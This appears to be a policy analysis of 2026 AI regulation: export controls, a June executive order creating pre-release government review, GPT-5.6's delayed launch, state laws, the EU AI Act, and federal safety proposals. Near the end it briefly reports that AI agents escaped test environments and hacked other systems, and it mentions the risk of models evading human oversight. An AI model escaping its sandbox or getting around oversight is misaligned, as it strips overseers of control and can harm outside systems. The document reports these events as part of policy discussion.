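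CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes a choice between controlling too little, which can give adversaries military capabilities, and controlling too much, which does equally serious harm that is harder to explain. Securing a model's weights hardly affects legitimate users, but cutting off foreign access harms them greatly, and does little for security if those users can get the same help from another model.

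### The June executive order and GPT-5.6

The government can also examine a model before release through a voluntary review that does not depend on the model's export class. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to set up this review within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

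The order's 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to *other* trusted partners, so the wait before a public launch could be longer. Many summaries instead describe the period as 30 days before public release. An earlier plan had a 90-day window, which the president dropped after industry leaders objected, according to R Street Institute.

The review would suit the Boston company's API better than its open release. The company could give a few hospitals and utilities access to the API first and open it to everyone later. It could also give the same partners the weights first, but once it published them, it could no longer add safeguards for everyone or withdraw access. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so it might not cover a model that was dangerous mainly because of the information it could provide about pathogens.

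Section 3 of the order states that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this a stark contradiction. It was one politically, but the order's wording leaves room for the requirement, because the disclaimer applies only to section 3 and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The letter's legality therefore depends on export law, not on the executive order.

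OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 to a limited set of partners on June 26 and sharing their names with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch before the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI had waited 12 days for an approval that no published law required.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information.

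In October, Adam Conner followed his Center for American Progress analysis with *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system. Conner asks which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Foundation for American Innovation, whose politics are very different, had already called the program a de facto involuntary licensing regime in June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). HSF Kramer considers the review voluntary on its face but risky to refuse, because export controls may follow.

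The evidence for a licensing system is good but limited. Developers have reason to think that refusing to cooperate will bring a letter like Anthropic's, as Kessler hinted to Congress in July. However, HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had cooperated with the government before releasing Fable and received its letter anyway, so cooperation did not guarantee permission the way a license would. The system also has no public standard, deadline for officials or right of appeal, so in some respects it protects developers less than ordinary licensing does.

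While the criteria are secret, outsiders would also struggle to detect political favoritism. The Center for American Progress suggests that officials could name one political party a trusted partner and not the other, giving that party better AI tools before an election. The center offers no evidence that anyone has done this.

### Duties that do not depend on export class

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, and the European Union has its AI Act. None of these laws depends on whether weights are a munition or a dual-use item. The Boston company would probably have to comply with all three, because it is large, its model is above their compute thresholds and it has customers in each place.

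| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | The Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce serious risks and secure the models |
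| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) lists the state deadlines and the New York fine, and The Next Web reported the European fines in August. A European fine of 3 percent would be $60 million for a company with $2 billion in revenue. The American fines are small by comparison, and neither state requires a company to get approval before releasing a model.

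The California law covers some dangers that export law does not. The safety framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights and how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company would have to do this even if all its employees and customers were American. But the company mostly writes its own framework, so a weak one could satisfy much of the law.

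Publishing the weights would end export control but not these duties. The EU AI Act partly exempts open-source developers. If anyone may use, modify and share a model, and its weights and architecture are public, the developer does not have to prepare some of the technical documents that other developers must prepare for regulators and business customers. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Boston company used at least ten times that amount, so it would normally have the full set of duties even after publication.

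The European law may also apply to accidents inside a laboratory. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web. If they are right, even the strictest of the three laws does not regulate these tests, which involve a developer's newest and least tested models.

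The state laws may not last in their present form. Pillsbury reports that in June 2026 a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress proposed a federal framework that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### Proposals for a federal safety law

Several proposals would give the government explicit authority to restrict models, so that it would no longer have to rely on export law. The Center for American Progress cites the AI Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Act, both introduced in Congress in 2026, as early attempts to address some of these issues. Its own plan would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote by Congress to overturn the decision.

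Maldonado would start with a process closer to how software companies handle security flaws. Officials would tell the developer about the problem in confidence, set a deadline for fixing it, and escalate only if the fix failed. Before restricting a closed American model, they would also have to show that no open or foreign model already offered the same ability. Under that test, Commerce would have had to answer Anthropic's claim that other public models could do what Fable had done.

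Rasser proposes a permanent review agency built on CAISI. It would examine leading models for 30 days before release, mostly while developers were running their own tests. In an emergency it would have 72 hours to check a claim and could then issue a temporary order, with written findings due within 30 days. The response would depend on the danger:

1. For a narrow way around the safeguards, the company would patch the model and monitor its use.
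2. If the model gave moderate help to attackers, the company would limit access and keep more detailed logs.
3. If attackers could bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous ability, the agency would restrict the model until the company fixed the problem.
4. An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

Courts could review an order, and it would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. Critics fear that the industry would capture the agency. Rasser answers that the June shutdown began with a private report from Amazon's chief executive to the Treasury secretary, so a company already had more influence than a fair process would allow. This is a good answer about the process, but it does not show that an agency would resist years of lobbying.

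Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would go further. In June 2026 he called for mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law that would also place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

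Under Amodei's plan, officials could act before the Boston company had any weights to export, and the nationality of its staff would not matter. Axios reported in December that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since a leading developer may benefit from rules that smaller rivals find expensive. But the waiting period would most delay the strongest developers, including Anthropic.
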